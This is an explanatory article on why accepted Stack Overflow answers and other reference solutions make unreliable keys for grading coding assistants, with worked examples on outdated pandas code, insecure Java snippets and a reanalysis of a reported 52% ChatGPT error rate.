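# Unreliable reference answers in evaluations of coding assistants

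## What a coding score is checked against

A coding assistant is a program, today almost always a large language model with some tooling around it, that writes or explains code on request. Researchers and companies compare assistants by error rate, the share of answers marked wrong on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or programming tasks. They check each answer against a reference, which may be a model solution, a working program, a set of automatic tests, or an answer that a programmer has already approved on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. People made these references, often years earlier and for other purposes, and some are outdated, insecure or wrong. An error rate, such as the finding by Purdue University researchers that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information, therefore depends on the references as well as on the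 assistant.

In an invented example, a programmer asks on Stack Overflow in 2014 how to add a row to a table in pandas, a Python library for tabular data. Someone replies with `df = df.append(row, ignore_index=True)`, which works, and the asker marks it as the accepted answer. Pandas 2.0, released in April 2023, removed `append`, so that line now raises an error on an up-to-date installation. In 2026 a researcher puts the same question to a coding assistant and gets `df = pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([row])], ignore_index=True)`. A marker who compares this reply with the accepted answer sees a different function and may well mark it wrong, although running both lines in current pandas would show that the assistant's code works and the accepted answer no longer does.

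The *reference* is whatever a benchmark treats as correct when it grades an answer. Here it is the accepted answer from 2014; elsewhere it may be a program, a database query or a set of tests. The *grader* marks each answer right or wrong, and may be a person, a test run, a comparison or another model. An assistant's *true error rate* is the share of its answers that are wrong, and its *reported error rate* is the share that the grader marks wrong. When the grader marks the working `concat` line wrong, that is a *false rejection*. If another assistant replies with the old `append` line, the grader marks it right because it matches the reference exactly, even though it causes an error in a current project. That is a *false acceptance*. False rejections raise the reported error rate and false acceptances lower it, so when the two are equally common, the reported rate matches the true rate even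 though many individual marks are wrong.

Whether the old line is in fact wrong depends on the pandas version. It is a good answer for a programmer who has to use pandas 1.3, where `append` still works. The invented question doesn't mention a version, so it has no settled correct answer until somebody decides which version counts.

### Four ways of grading

The simplest graders compare text, without running any code. BLEU, a score from machine translation research, measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with the reference, and CodeBLEU adapts it to code by also comparing the programs' structure. Grading this way means assuming that the reference is right and that correct answers look alike. The `concat` line shares little with the accepted answer beyond `df =` and `ignore_index=True`. The line `df.append(row, ignore_index=True)`, without the `df =`, shares nearly everything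 with the accepted answer but was wrong even in 2014, because `append` returned a new table and left the old one unchanged. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of 42 studies that used language models to judge software work, that text-similarity scores rely heavily on high-quality references, typically the work of human experts, and often disagree with human judgement.

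A person or a language model (a *model judge*) can instead read the answer beside the reference and judge whether the two amount to the same solution. In *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), a benchmark of questions about whole code repositories, a model judge is given the question and a reference answer, and rates the assistant's answer from 1 to 10 on correctness, completeness, faithfulness and conciseness. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), an expert wrote the reference, and a model judge gave each answer 0 to 5 points according to how many of the expert's core teaching points it covered. The judge matched a human expert's score exactly in 55% of cases and came within one point in about 92%. These figures test the judge but not the reference, because the human and the model scored answers against the same expert text and could agree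 perfectly even if that text was wrong. Grading by meaning allows for different wording, but it allows for a different solution only if the grader knows enough to see that the solution also works and has instructions loose enough to accept it.

With an *execution test*, the grader runs the code and checks what it does, so the tests themselves are the reference. Results often appear as Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. The wording of the code no longer matters, so the `concat` line passes, and so should `df.loc[len(df)] = row`, which adds the row to the existing table in place. But the result can depend on choices that the question didn't specify. If the test machine has pandas 1.3 installed, the obsolete `append` line passes too. If the test inspects the table that a function returns, the in-place solution can fail, although nobody asked for a returned table.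 Trusting a test result means assuming that the tests cover everything the question asked for and nothing else. Audits of SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to real repositories, have found tests that check too little and tests that demand too much. Good tests also take a lot of human effort, which He and colleagues note goes into both designing them and setting up the machines to run them. Tests also miss much of what programmers care about. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, concludes that passing is weak evidence that code is readable, efficient or secure. It cites a benchmark, BaxBench, in which exploits succeeded against around half of each model's functionally correct back-end programs.

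The remaining way to check an answer is to ask someone who knows the subject, with no fixed key. An experienced pandas user will recognise that both `concat` and the in-place line are sound, will know that `append` has been removed, and can run all three if in doubt. A paper by He and colleagues calls evaluation by experienced developers the ideal, but also reports a survey in which 84% of software-engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, specialised knowledge and money it takes. Graders also tire, and relying on one means assuming that this expert is up to date on the library, checked the code instead of skimming it, and would have given the same mark as another expert. The reference is now a person's knowledge, which outsiders can inspect only if the expert writes down reasons.

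A model can also judge code without a reference answer. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to judge the correctness of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, frequently misjudged code. It dates from 2023 and current models are far stronger programmers, so the result gives only a rough idea of how often a judge would err today.

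### How an answer comes to be accepted

The tick on an accepted answer records the judgement of one person, the asker, though accepted answers are tempting as references because there are so many of them and they are already marked. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the tick means only that "the author received an answer that worked for them personally". The rules on Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion site for the network that includes Stack Overflow, allow one accepted answer at a time, from 15 minutes after the question is posted, and let the asker change or withdraw the choice later. Askers may also accept their own answer after 48 hours. The same page advises them to pick whatever helped them most, and in 2019 a commenter there objected that this could mean accepting an answer that doesn't address the question as written. This is a problem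 for a benchmark because the assistant sees only the question as written. If the asker's actual problem emerged later, in comments, the accepted answer may solve something the assistant never saw.

Askers tend to accept answers early. Wang, Chen and Hassan (2017), in *Understanding the Factors for Fast Answers in Technical Q&A Websites*, looked at 55,853 Stack Overflow questions from 2015 that had an accepted answer and a score above 1. Of these, 69.2% got their accepted answer within an hour and 91.8% within a day. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, found that 42% of questions across 250 Stack Exchange communities received exactly one answer, in data running to 2014. When an asker accepts the only answer half an hour after posting the question, it means that their immediate problem went away.

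Other users vote on posts. An upvote is supposed to mean that a post is "interesting, well-researched, and useful", and a downvote that it is wrong, badly researched or unclear. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Users normally need 15 reputation points, earned through contributions, to vote up and 125 to vote down, although Stack Overflow (2025) has since given newcomers some "free votes" before they reach those thresholds. Until September 2021, the site pinned the accepted answer to the top of the page. Then, after research for a project on outdated answers, Stack Overflow staff stopped pinning it and began sorting answers by score.

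Votes partly follow the asker's choice of accepted answer. Burghardt and colleagues modelled which answers people voted for or accepted, and the strongest predictors were an answer's position on the page and its share of the page's words. Askers relied on these cues more than voters did. Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, though acceptance had not changed the answer. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness* (2025) cites earlier work on Stack Overflow, which similarly found that once an answer was accepted, people voted for it over rivals whose scores had been as high or higher. All of this evidence is observational, so longer and higher-placed answers may have drawn votes partly because they were better, and late voters may be different people from early ones. Still, the correlation between score and acceptance was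 only 0.1 to 0.2, and Burghardt and colleagues suggest that a high score may be a better sign of quality than acceptance.

A benchmark that draws on accepted Stack Overflow answers uses mostly text that is no longer being updated. The site's help text warns that askers might not move the acceptance mark when a better answer arrives. Other users can edit an accepted answer, but Wiratsin, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements*, found that only 16.11% of the 874,438 accepted Java answers in a copy of the site from the end of 2020 had ever been edited. Many of the rest needed no editing. However, they also cite a study of 1,221 comments on answers, in which requests for an update were common. Of those requests, 55.3% got a response within a day, but 36.5% had got none after a year. The people who might respond are also leaving. Programmers asked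 1,304 new questions in July 2026, compared with about 207,000 in March 2014, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026).

### Three ways a reference fails

Some references were never right. If the asker in 2014 had accepted `df.append(row, ignore_index=True)` with no assignment, the reference would have been wrong from the start. Such answers can survive because the asker misread the result, or fixed the problem some other way while trying the advice. A more awkward case is an answer that solved the asker's problem but was still bad. A programmer whose script stops with a certificate error may accept an answer that switches certificate checking off, which removes the error but also the protection against a server impersonating the real one. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness* cites research which found that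 the tick, the answerer's reputation and the score can all mislead people into adopting insecure code. When the insecure answer is the reference, an assistant that repeats it gets a false acceptance, and one that explains how to install the right certificate risks a false rejection.

Other references were right once, like the `append` line. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019) examined answers that users had flagged as obsolete, and 44.1% of them were accepted answers. After the flag, 30.7% of the accepted answers were updated, compared with 24.8% of the others, so acceptance seems to attract some maintenance, but more than two-thirds of the flagged answers were left unchanged. Some flagged answers may never have been right. In one of the study's cases, a commenter pointed out within two minutes of posting that the answer relied on an obsolete function. When a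 reference was once right, benchmark makers can sometimes make it valid again by stating which version the question concerns. If the benchmark specifies pandas 1.3, the `append` line is correct, and an assistant that offers it deserves credit.

A reference answer can be correct without being the only correct answer. Wiratsin and colleagues describe an accepted answer from November 2016 on how to tell a Java testing library which port to use. The code set the port inside each test. In December 2018 an edit moved that step into a method that runs before the tests, which is tidier. Both versions work, but a strict comparison with either would penalize an assistant that gave the other. Stack Overflow long encouraged the idea that a question has one answer. Stack Overflow (2026) describes the site's past as the place for a "single right answer" and opened it to open-ended questions from all users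 only on February 19, 2026. Its Populist badge goes to people whose answer has more than double the score of an accepted answer that itself scored above 10; 21 people earned it that February. Some of those winning answers replace an outdated solution and others offer a different approach to the same problem, and a benchmark maker cannot tell which from the badge alone.

A wrong or outdated reference causes errors in both directions, because the grader can reject good answers that differ from it and accept bad ones that copy it. A reference that is only one of several good answers causes false rejections, which make assistants look worse than they are. This fault is also the hardest to find by inspecting the references. Running the old `append` line in current pandas reveals the problem immediately, as does running the version without the assignment and then looking at the table. The Java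 answer from 2016 works, so nobody would suspect it until they read the correct answers that the grader had rejected.

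## Checking whether accepted Stack Overflow answers are right

There is no good estimate of how many accepted Stack Overflow answers are wrong. Researchers have looked for one kind of fault at a time, such as outdated code or weak encryption, and mostly in places where they expected to find it. Their figures run from 0.36% to 100%, mostly because each team defined faults differently and divided by a different number of answers.

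### Outdated answers

*An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* uses readers' comments to find outdated answers. It searched an August 2017 copy of the site for answers with a comment that contained "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". It excluded threads in which the question or an answer used the same word, because obsolescence might be the topic there. That left 52,177 answers, about 0.2% of the 23 million then on the site. The worst-affected tag was the JavaScript platform node.js, at 0.36%. Both percentages leave out obsolete answers that nobody complained about.

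The authors read 669 of the flagged answers and found that 167 (25%) were not obsolete. In one case, a commenter had only said that the result of a function call would be obsolete as soon as it arrived. The authors kept sampling until they had 669 obsolete answers, and based their more detailed findings on those.

Of the 52,177 answers that readers flagged as obsolete, 58.4% were flagged within a day of posting, and the authors infer that more than half of the obsolete answers were probably obsolete from the start. So a benchmark maker who collects only recent answers will still collect some stale ones. The true share among all obsolete answers is probably lower than 58.4%, because people read and comment on an answer mostly when it is new, and one that goes stale five years later may never be flagged.

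Complaints often led to no correction. Among the 669 real cases, users updated the answer in 20.5% and added a new answer in 6.3%, on average 118 days after the complaint. A search for askers who had moved their tick to a different answer after a complaint found none. This is the paper's most worrying result for a benchmark that uses the tick to choose its reference answers.

The study classed 63.8% of the cases as "legacy", meaning that the answer still works on older software but something newer has replaced it. In the rest, the answer no longer works. New versions of third-party libraries caused 31.7% of the cases and changes to programming languages another 30.9%, so in many cases a benchmark could keep the reference answer correct by naming a software version, such as pandas 1.3.

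The same study also looked for outdated answers without relying on complaints. Internet standards are published in numbered documents called RFCs, and a newer RFC often replaces an older one. Of 21,591 answers that mentioned RFCs, 10,793 (about half) relied on one that had since been replaced, and users had updated only 611 of those. An answer can cite a replaced RFC and still give good advice, so this is not an error rate. But it is far higher than the 0.2% found through complaints, which suggests that readers report only a small share of outdated answers.

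Nobody acts on nearly one-third of the useful feedback that readers post, according to *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (Bappon, Roy and colleagues, 2026). The figure comes from Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang's 2023 study of update requests, which Wiratsin and colleagues also cite.

Other papers report much lower numbers. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) cites research in which users edited only 4.6% of answers after any comment, and *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, 2026) cites a similar figure of about 5%. These figures are compatible with the one-third because they include all comments, even thanks, jokes and follow-up questions. The one-third covers only comments that ask for a change, about half of those that Sheikhaei's team read. Either way, many accepted answers have an unheeded correction in their comments, which a benchmark loses if it copies only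 the answer.

### Insecure answers

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, found insecure code in 239 of 536 accepted answers (45%). The figure depends heavily on how they chose the answers. They began with 25,855 snippets from answers whose Java code called a security library. These were too many to read, so they used a tool that detects duplicated code and kept the 8,690 snippets that had a near-copy elsewhere on the site. They labelled these by hand and removed those unrelated to security. That left 1,429 answers, of which askers had accepted 536.

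The 45% rate applies only to accepted answers that contain repeated Java security code. Most accepted answers are about something else, so a benchmark maker can't use the figure to judge an answer on sorting a list. Selecting repeated code also favoured popular answers, since those in the sample had more views than those left out. The rate varied widely by security topic. Of the 505 answers about SSL/TLS, the protocols that protect web connections, 355 (70%) were insecure, compared with 6% of answers about public-key encryption.

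The labels came from a list of rules. One of the insecure examples creates a pair of keys for RSA, a common public-key encryption method, with a length of 1,024 bits:

```java
KeyPairGenerator kpg = KeyPairGenerator.getInstance("RSA");
kpg.initialize(1024);
```

The rules call for at least 2,048 bits, so the repair changes one number:

```java
KeyPairGenerator kpg = KeyPairGenerator.getInstance("RSA");
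kpg.initialize(2048);
```

Both versions run and produce working keys, so both pass an ordinary execution test. A grader that compares text will also score them almost the same. Chen and colleagues found 40 groups of near-identical code that mixed secure and insecure versions. In the ten groups they studied closely, the versions differed only in a setting like this one.

Readers can't count on comments to catch such faults. The largest group of insecure copies consisted of 32 answers whose code trusts every certificate, much like the advice described earlier. Askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in production, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had no warning.

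Whether the asker accepted an answer doesn't indicate whether its code is secure. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. The evidence suggests that votes don't separate secure from insecure code either. Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones, 14 against 5, but the paper's significance test found no sign of a real difference (p = 0.97). The test compares the ranking of all the scores, and a few very popular insecure answers can raise the average without changing the ranking much, so the higher average doesn't show that voters prefer insecure code.

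Developers reuse this code, or code very like it. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) collected 4,019 security-related snippets from Android discussions and trained a classifier on 1,360 that they had labelled by hand. It marked 1,161 of the 4,019 as insecure. They then searched 1.3 million Google Play apps for matching code and found at least one of the snippets in 15.4% of them. Of the apps with a match, 97.9% contained an insecure snippet. A match doesn't prove that a developer copied from Stack Overflow, since the app and the post may both draw on the same tutorial. But the matches suggest that the insecure snippets function as developers need, which is enough for an answer to be accepted.

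The number of snippets counted as insecure depends on the labelling rules. Fischer and colleagues aimed to label only definitely vulnerable code as insecure, so they did not flag code that used the ageing SHA-1 hash function, which they considered bad practice but not easy to exploit. Chen and colleagues counted SHA-1 signatures as insecure. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a systematic review, covers four studies of forum snippets, which found misuse rates from 48% to 90%. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a library offers to programmers, and the review counts a snippet as a misuse if it uses a security API incorrectly even once.

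Stack Overflow users seldom repair insecure code. Using a classifier, Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, found comments about security on 3.1 million posts. Only 98,139 of those posts, about 3%, had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share with security edits is higher, since most code edits on the site have no description.

### Fragile code and weaker answers

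An answer can be up to date and secure but still break a library's rules. *Can ChatGPT replace StackOverflow?* (2023) gives the example of a Java class for reading and writing files. Reading can fail, for instance when another process closes the file, so correct code has to catch the error. It also has to close the file afterwards, or a long-running program may run out of file handles. Code that skips both steps still works in a quick trial.

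In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (ICSE 2018), Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues looked for this sort of fault. Their tool learned the usual patterns of calls from Java projects on GitHub, then looked for Stack Overflow snippets that departed from them. It flagged 31% of 217,818 posts. According to Pereira's class slides on the paper (2018), the patterns covered 100 Java and Android APIs, so the 31% is a share of posts that use those APIs, not of all posts with code.

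According to a summary on the research blog Chuniversiteit, the team checked 400 posts by hand and found that about three-quarters of the flags were real misuses. Correcting for the false flags lowers the 31% figure to roughly 23%, not counting any misuses that the tool missed. According to the same summary, code from the flagged posts would probably cause a crash in 76% of cases if reused unchanged, and leave an action incomplete in another 18%.

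Even a real misuse may not make the answer wrong. People who answer questions often leave out error handling so that the relevant line stands out, and they expect the asker to add it. Whether the omission is a fault in a reference answer depends on what the benchmark asks for. A short answer is right if the question is how to read a file, but it is a poor reference if the assistant has to write a function for a server. In that case, a grader that follows the reference closely may penalise an assistant for adding the missing steps. Acceptance made little difference here too, with misuse rates in Pereira's slides of 29% for posts that users had accepted or endorsed and 34% for the others.

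In two other studies, people judged whole answers, including the explanation. Delile, Radel and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Privacy Questions From Stack Overflow*, took 82 privacy questions and paired the accepted answer to each, or the highest-voted answer if none was accepted, with a reply from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three people with privacy expertise compared each pair without labels, but they could often have guessed the source because ChatGPT's replies averaged 289 words and the Stack Overflow answers 93.

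For 46 of the 82 questions, at least two of the three experts said that the answers agreed. For the other 36, a majority preferred the Stack Overflow answer in 15 cases and ChatGPT's in 12, and there was no majority in nine. The paper reports an accuracy of 74% for Stack Overflow and 71% for ChatGPT. It counts the 46 agreements as correct for both, so Stack Overflow gets 61 out of 82. Nobody checked whether the answers that agreed were correct, and both could be wrong. The 74% therefore measures how often the experts thought the Stack Overflow answer was at least as good as one from a model that is now very old.

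By the same counts, a grader that treated the Stack Overflow answers as correct and rejected every reply that disagreed with them would have rejected 36 of ChatGPT's answers, including 12 that the experts preferred to the Stack Overflow answer.

Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, studied whether askers favour answers from men. As part of this, they gave crowd workers with IT jobs short questions that had exactly two answers and asked which was better, without showing names, votes or accepted-answer ticks. On the 184 questions with usable ratings, the workers' choice matched the accepted answer 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

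With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 73%. It is also not an error rate for accepted answers, because the workers picked the better of two answers and both may have been right. The workers had only the text, whereas the asker had the program with the problem in it and could try each suggestion. The workers also didn't agree much with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.30.

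The experts in the privacy study did no better, scoring 0.26 to 0.41 on a similar scale when they judged whether two answers agreed. Agreement was much higher, at 0.96, in the study of obsolete answers, where two researchers separately recorded what users had done after each complaint. This is probably because raters can check on the page whether somebody updated an answer, but have to decide for themselves what makes one answer better than another.

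### Repeating the audits

All of these studies describe Stack Overflow at one moment, but users keep editing it. To test how much that matters, Jallow and Bugiel reviewed 42 papers on the security or bugs of Stack Overflow code and repeated six of the studies on later copies of the site. Four of the six gave significantly different results.

| What the original study measured | Original result | Result on later data |
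|---|---|---|
| Accepted Python answers with an insecure snippet | 9.8% of 7,444 (2018) | 2.2% of 10,139 (2022) |
| Flags from DICOS, a detector of insecure C, C++ and Android code, that were correct | 91% (2020) | 11% (2022) |
| Weak C and C++ snippets that improved after one revision | 30.1% (2018) | 3.1% (2022) |
| Accepted JavaScript snippets with no rule violation | none of 336,643 (2018) | nine (2022) |
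| Insecure Java encryption snippets, from the 2017 study of Android apps | 687 traced (2016) | nine repaired by 2023 |
| Java encryption snippets, from a follow-up to that study | 16,343 labelled (2018) | eight changed label by 2023 |

The drop for Python is the most encouraging result in the table. A difference in software can't explain it, because Jallow and Bugiel ran the original team's published code on the 2018 data and got the original numbers. But users' repairs may explain only part of the drop. The study covered answers to questions that GitHub projects link to, and in four years that set grew from 44,966 answers to 72,202, while the number of code snippets in it fell by more than half. The method is also crude, since it searches for the names of functions that programmers are known to use insecurely.

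DICOS matters most to anyone who hopes to clean references automatically. It compares the first and latest versions of a post instead of analysing the code for weaknesses directly. It looks for changes in calls to security functions, in the order in which the code runs, and in nearby security-related words. If it finds at least two of these kinds of change, it flags the code as insecure. Its developers checked a sample of flagged posts and found that 1,265 of 1,388 were insecure, a precision of 91%. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated the check with newer data, 194 of 1,788 were insecure, a precision of 11%. At that rate, someone using DICOS to remove insecure references would discard about eight secure ones for every insecure one.

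Jallow and Bugiel attribute the fall to changes in the code on the site, but their own account leaves room for other causes. They had to fix several bugs in the released software, and they found that one of its methods for pairing snippets produced many false positives. On the same 2020 data its makers had used, it flagged 26,550 posts, compared with the 12,458 the makers had reported, so its results differed even without newer data. Different people also did the checking, and they may have been stricter. Whichever cause matters most, later users could not rely on the published precision of 91% to predict how often the tool's flags would be right.

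The C and C++ comparison has a similar problem. The team could no longer obtain the program that the original study used to recognise C code, so they skipped that step. They also scanned the later data with a newer version of the checking tool. Either change could account for some of the fall from 30.1% to 3.1%.

The problem with the JavaScript study is how it defines a fault. The 100% at the top of the published range comes from its finding that every accepted snippet broke a rule. The rules come from ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for likely errors and for style, and 82.9% of the violations concerned style, such as missing semicolons. The original study also counted snippets as faulty if ESLint could not parse them. Jallow and Bugiel found that 45.5% of the snippets had parse errors and no other violation, which is unsurprising for code fragments posted to illustrate a point.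 Going from no clean snippets to nine changes the result but has no practical importance.

The findings of the two encryption studies held up because almost nobody had repaired the code. Jallow and Bugiel could trace 687 insecure snippets from the 2016 data, and only nine had become secure seven years later. They suggest that repairing encryption code takes specialists, and few specialists visit the site. It would be unwise to assume that later edits to reference answers of this sort have fixed the faults that Chen and colleagues or Fischer and colleagues found. For Python, by contrast, an estimate from 2018 may be several times too high for today's site.

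### Checking one accepted answer

Someone has to take the time to examine a particular accepted answer to tell whether it is right, because none of these percentages can settle that. The studies above suggest five checks, listed here starting with those that take the least effort.

1. Read the question as posted, and write down when the answer appeared, when somebody last edited it and which version of the language or library it concerns. If the question gives no version, choose one and record the choice. Make sure that the answer deals with the question as written and not with a problem that came up later in the comments.

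2. Read all the comments, and any newer or higher-scored answers. Stack Overflow shows only a few comments by default, as Bappon and colleagues point out, so expand the rest. Compare the date of each correction with the date of the last edit, since the author may already have acted on it. In 44.8% of the real cases in the study of obsolete answers, a comment supplied the updated solution. Don't take a complaint on trust, as a quarter of the flagged answers in that study were not obsolete, and don't take silence as approval.

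3. Run the code, both in the version that the question concerns and in the current one. Look at the result as well as for errors, or faults like the missing assignment in the pandas example will slip through. Keep a note of everything that you had to add, since a failure may lie in the added code and not in the answer. This is the slow step. For *Can Issues Reported at Stack Overflow Questions be Reproduced?* (2019), researchers tried to reproduce the problems described in 400 questions. They had to modify 68% of the code segments, and a further 22% never showed the problem at all. The work took 200 hours, or half an hour per question, and code from answers is unlikely to be much quicker.

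4. Check security even if the question never mentions it. Look for switched-off certificate checks, passwords or keys written into the code, short keys and broken encryption methods. A scanner can suggest lines to look at, but somebody has to read each one, and a clean scan is weak evidence. Use a current list of rules. The 2019 list from Chen and colleagues accepts version 1.1 of the TLS protocol, which the internet's standards body formally retired in 2021.

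5. Look up every function that the answer calls in the current official documentation. It should show whether the function still exists, what has replaced it and what the caller must do, such as close a file or handle an error. It will often settle an argument in the comments as well. If the documentation recommends a different approach but the old one still works, the answer is one of several right ones, and the grader needs to know that.

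Running the code isn't enough to show that an accepted answer is right. Chen and colleagues describe a 2011 question that asked for a fast and simple way to encrypt and decrypt text in Java. The asker accepted an answer that used DES, an old and insecure method. An answer like that can do everything the asker wanted and pass any test of whether the text comes back intact. The faults turn up in the second and fourth checks. Several commenters later pointed out the weakness, and in 2013 somebody posted a secure alternative.

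Raters should give each answer one of a few narrow verdicts: right, right only for a stated version, working but insecure, wrong, or impossible to decide. They are more likely to agree on these than on a score for general quality, particularly if two people judge separately and then compare evidence. They should record the version tested, the documentation consulted and the date with each verdict, because answers can change. Jallow and Bugiel give the example of a C snippet, posted in January 2013, that contained three weaknesses. Researchers who looked at it in December 2018 correctly recorded that nobody had revised it, but by July 2020 somebody had fixed two of the three.

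## Reading an error rate graded against accepted answers

A published error rate may rest on hundreds of accepted answers that nobody has checked in this way. How far faults in those answers distort the rate depends on how the graders used them. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) reported that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information. The team recorded separately whether an answer was wrong and whether it differed from the accepted one, so the study is a good case to work through.

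### Where the 52% comes from

The team drew 517 questions from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow. They roughly balanced the sample by question type (debugging, how-to or conceptual), number of views (many, average or few), and whether the question came from before or after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. They pasted each question's title, text and tags into a fresh session of the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and kept the first reply.

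Equal-sized groups make it easy to compare kinds of question, but the overall error rate then depends on the share of each kind in the sample. A third of the sample came from the least-viewed 10% of questions, and ChatGPT got 58% of those wrong, compared with 45% of the most-viewed. If the team had sampled questions in proportion to how often programmers look them up, the overall rate would probably have been nearer 45%.

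Two of the researchers marked errors sentence by sentence, using a list of labels that they revised as they went. To check whether they were applying the labels consistently, they both labelled the same answers and calculated Fleiss's kappa, an agreement score read in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa was 0.45 on the first 20 answers. They discussed their disagreements, merged overlapping labels and rewrote vague ones. Kappa rose to 0.79 when they relabelled ten of the same answers, and to 0.83 on 20 new answers after another revision. They then divided the remaining answers between them, so only one person judged each. The whole process took 216 person-hours, about 25 minutes per answer.

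A kappa of 0.83 means the two labellers applied the rules in much the same way, but they could still have made the same mistakes.

The team marked a ChatGPT answer incorrect if it contained even one conceptual, factual, code or terminology error. A conceptual error meant that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. An answer with working code and one misused term therefore counted as incorrect. Of the incorrect answers, 54% had a conceptual error, 36% a factual error, 28% a code error and 12% a terminology error, and some had more than one kind. At most about 6% of all the answers can have failed on terminology alone, so accepting those would lower the error rate to no less than about 46%.

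The published figures don't allow the same calculation for factual or conceptual errors that left the solution usable. Kabir and colleagues say that some incorrect answers were mostly wrong while others had only a few bad lines. 52% of the answers had at least one wrong statement, but the share that would have left a programmer stuck was probably smaller. Only about 15% of all the answers had a code error, so a grader who only ran the code would have reported an error rate closer to 15%.

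GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and is long out of date, so the 52% doesn't apply to any assistant that a programmer would choose today.

### Wrong answers and different answers

To judge correctness, the labellers compared ChatGPT's answer with the accepted one and also consulted official documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They recorded consistency with the accepted answer separately, and the paper warns that "inconsistency does not imply incorrectness". They found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers differed from the accepted answer in some way, but some of the differences were hardly faults. For instance, 42% of the inconsistent answers offered a different number of solutions, such as four where the human had given one.

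The paper doesn't give the number of answers that were both wrong and different from the accepted one, but the two percentages limit how many could have been different without being wrong. If every wrong answer also differed from the accepted one, wrong answers would account for 52 of the 78 percentage points. So at least 26% of all the answers, about 134 of the 517, differed from the accepted answer without being wrong. If some wrong answers matched the accepted one, the share is higher, up to 48%, which is every correct answer. Even at the lower limit, more than half of ChatGPT's correct answers differed from the reference.

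A grader that treated every difference as an error would have reported an error rate of 78% for the same answers. At least a third of its rejections would have been false ones. The same subtraction works for each group of questions in the sample:

| Questions | Wrong | Different from the accepted answer | Different but not wrong (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 517 | 52% | 78% | 26% |
| Debugging | 55% | 83% | 28% |
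| How-to | 53% | 79% | 26% |
| Conceptual | 52% | 72% | 20% |
| Most viewed | 45% | 79% | 34% |
| Average views | 54% | 78% | 24% |
| Least viewed | 58% | 75% | 17% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 47% | 78% | 31% |
| Posted after | 58% | 78% | 20% |

(The error rates for the three question types average slightly more than 52%, a small inconsistency in the published figures.)

Counting every answer that differed from the accepted one as an error would have inflated the error rate and distorted comparisons between groups of questions. ChatGPT made clearly more errors on questions posted after its release, but 78% of its answers differed from the accepted ones for both older and newer questions, so this method would have missed the decline in accuracy. It would also have got the order backwards when comparing questions by number of views, because the least-viewed questions drew the most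 errors but, by a few points, the fewest differences.

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, measured the "reliability" of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, by how closely their answers to 768 questions resembled the accepted ones. They scored the resemblance with text-similarity software and also had the models rate it. They acknowledge that a question can have several good fixes, but they still searched the low-resemblance answers for topics that were hard for the models, and identified frameworks and libraries.

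The debugging row in the table is a reason to doubt that method. Debugging answers differed from the accepted answer significantly more often than other answers, but they were not wrong significantly more often. Kabir and colleagues noticed that almost half of the correct debugging answers produced the same output as the human answer with different logic or a different function or library. Low resemblance may pick out topics with many good solutions, which are not necessarily the ones models get wrong.

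Kabir's labellers avoided most of this problem by consulting other sources, but the accepted answers may still have affected the 52%. A labeller who trusted a faulty accepted answer could have rejected a correct response or accepted an incorrect one. Checking the documentation probably did more to prevent false rejections, because only a disagreement with the accepted answer gives the labeller a reason to look something up. The paper doesn't report how often labellers overruled the accepted answer because of the documentation. Counting these cases would have taken little extra work and given an estimate of how many accepted answers were faulty.

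### No error rate for the human answers

Kabir and colleagues labelled errors only in ChatGPT's answers. They used the human answers as a point of comparison and analysed their wording and tone. The study therefore can't show whether ChatGPT was wrong more often than the people on Stack Overflow.

The nearest thing to a comparison is a user study with twelve participants, eleven students and one software engineer. Each saw ChatGPT's answer and the human answer to up to eight questions, without being told which was which. They could run code and read documentation but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the correctness of the human answers 4.41 on average and ChatGPT's 3.21. This is weak evidence about human accuracy, because the ratings are opinions and cover only eight questions. Participants also correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's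 81% of the time, so any prejudice for or against it could have affected the scores.

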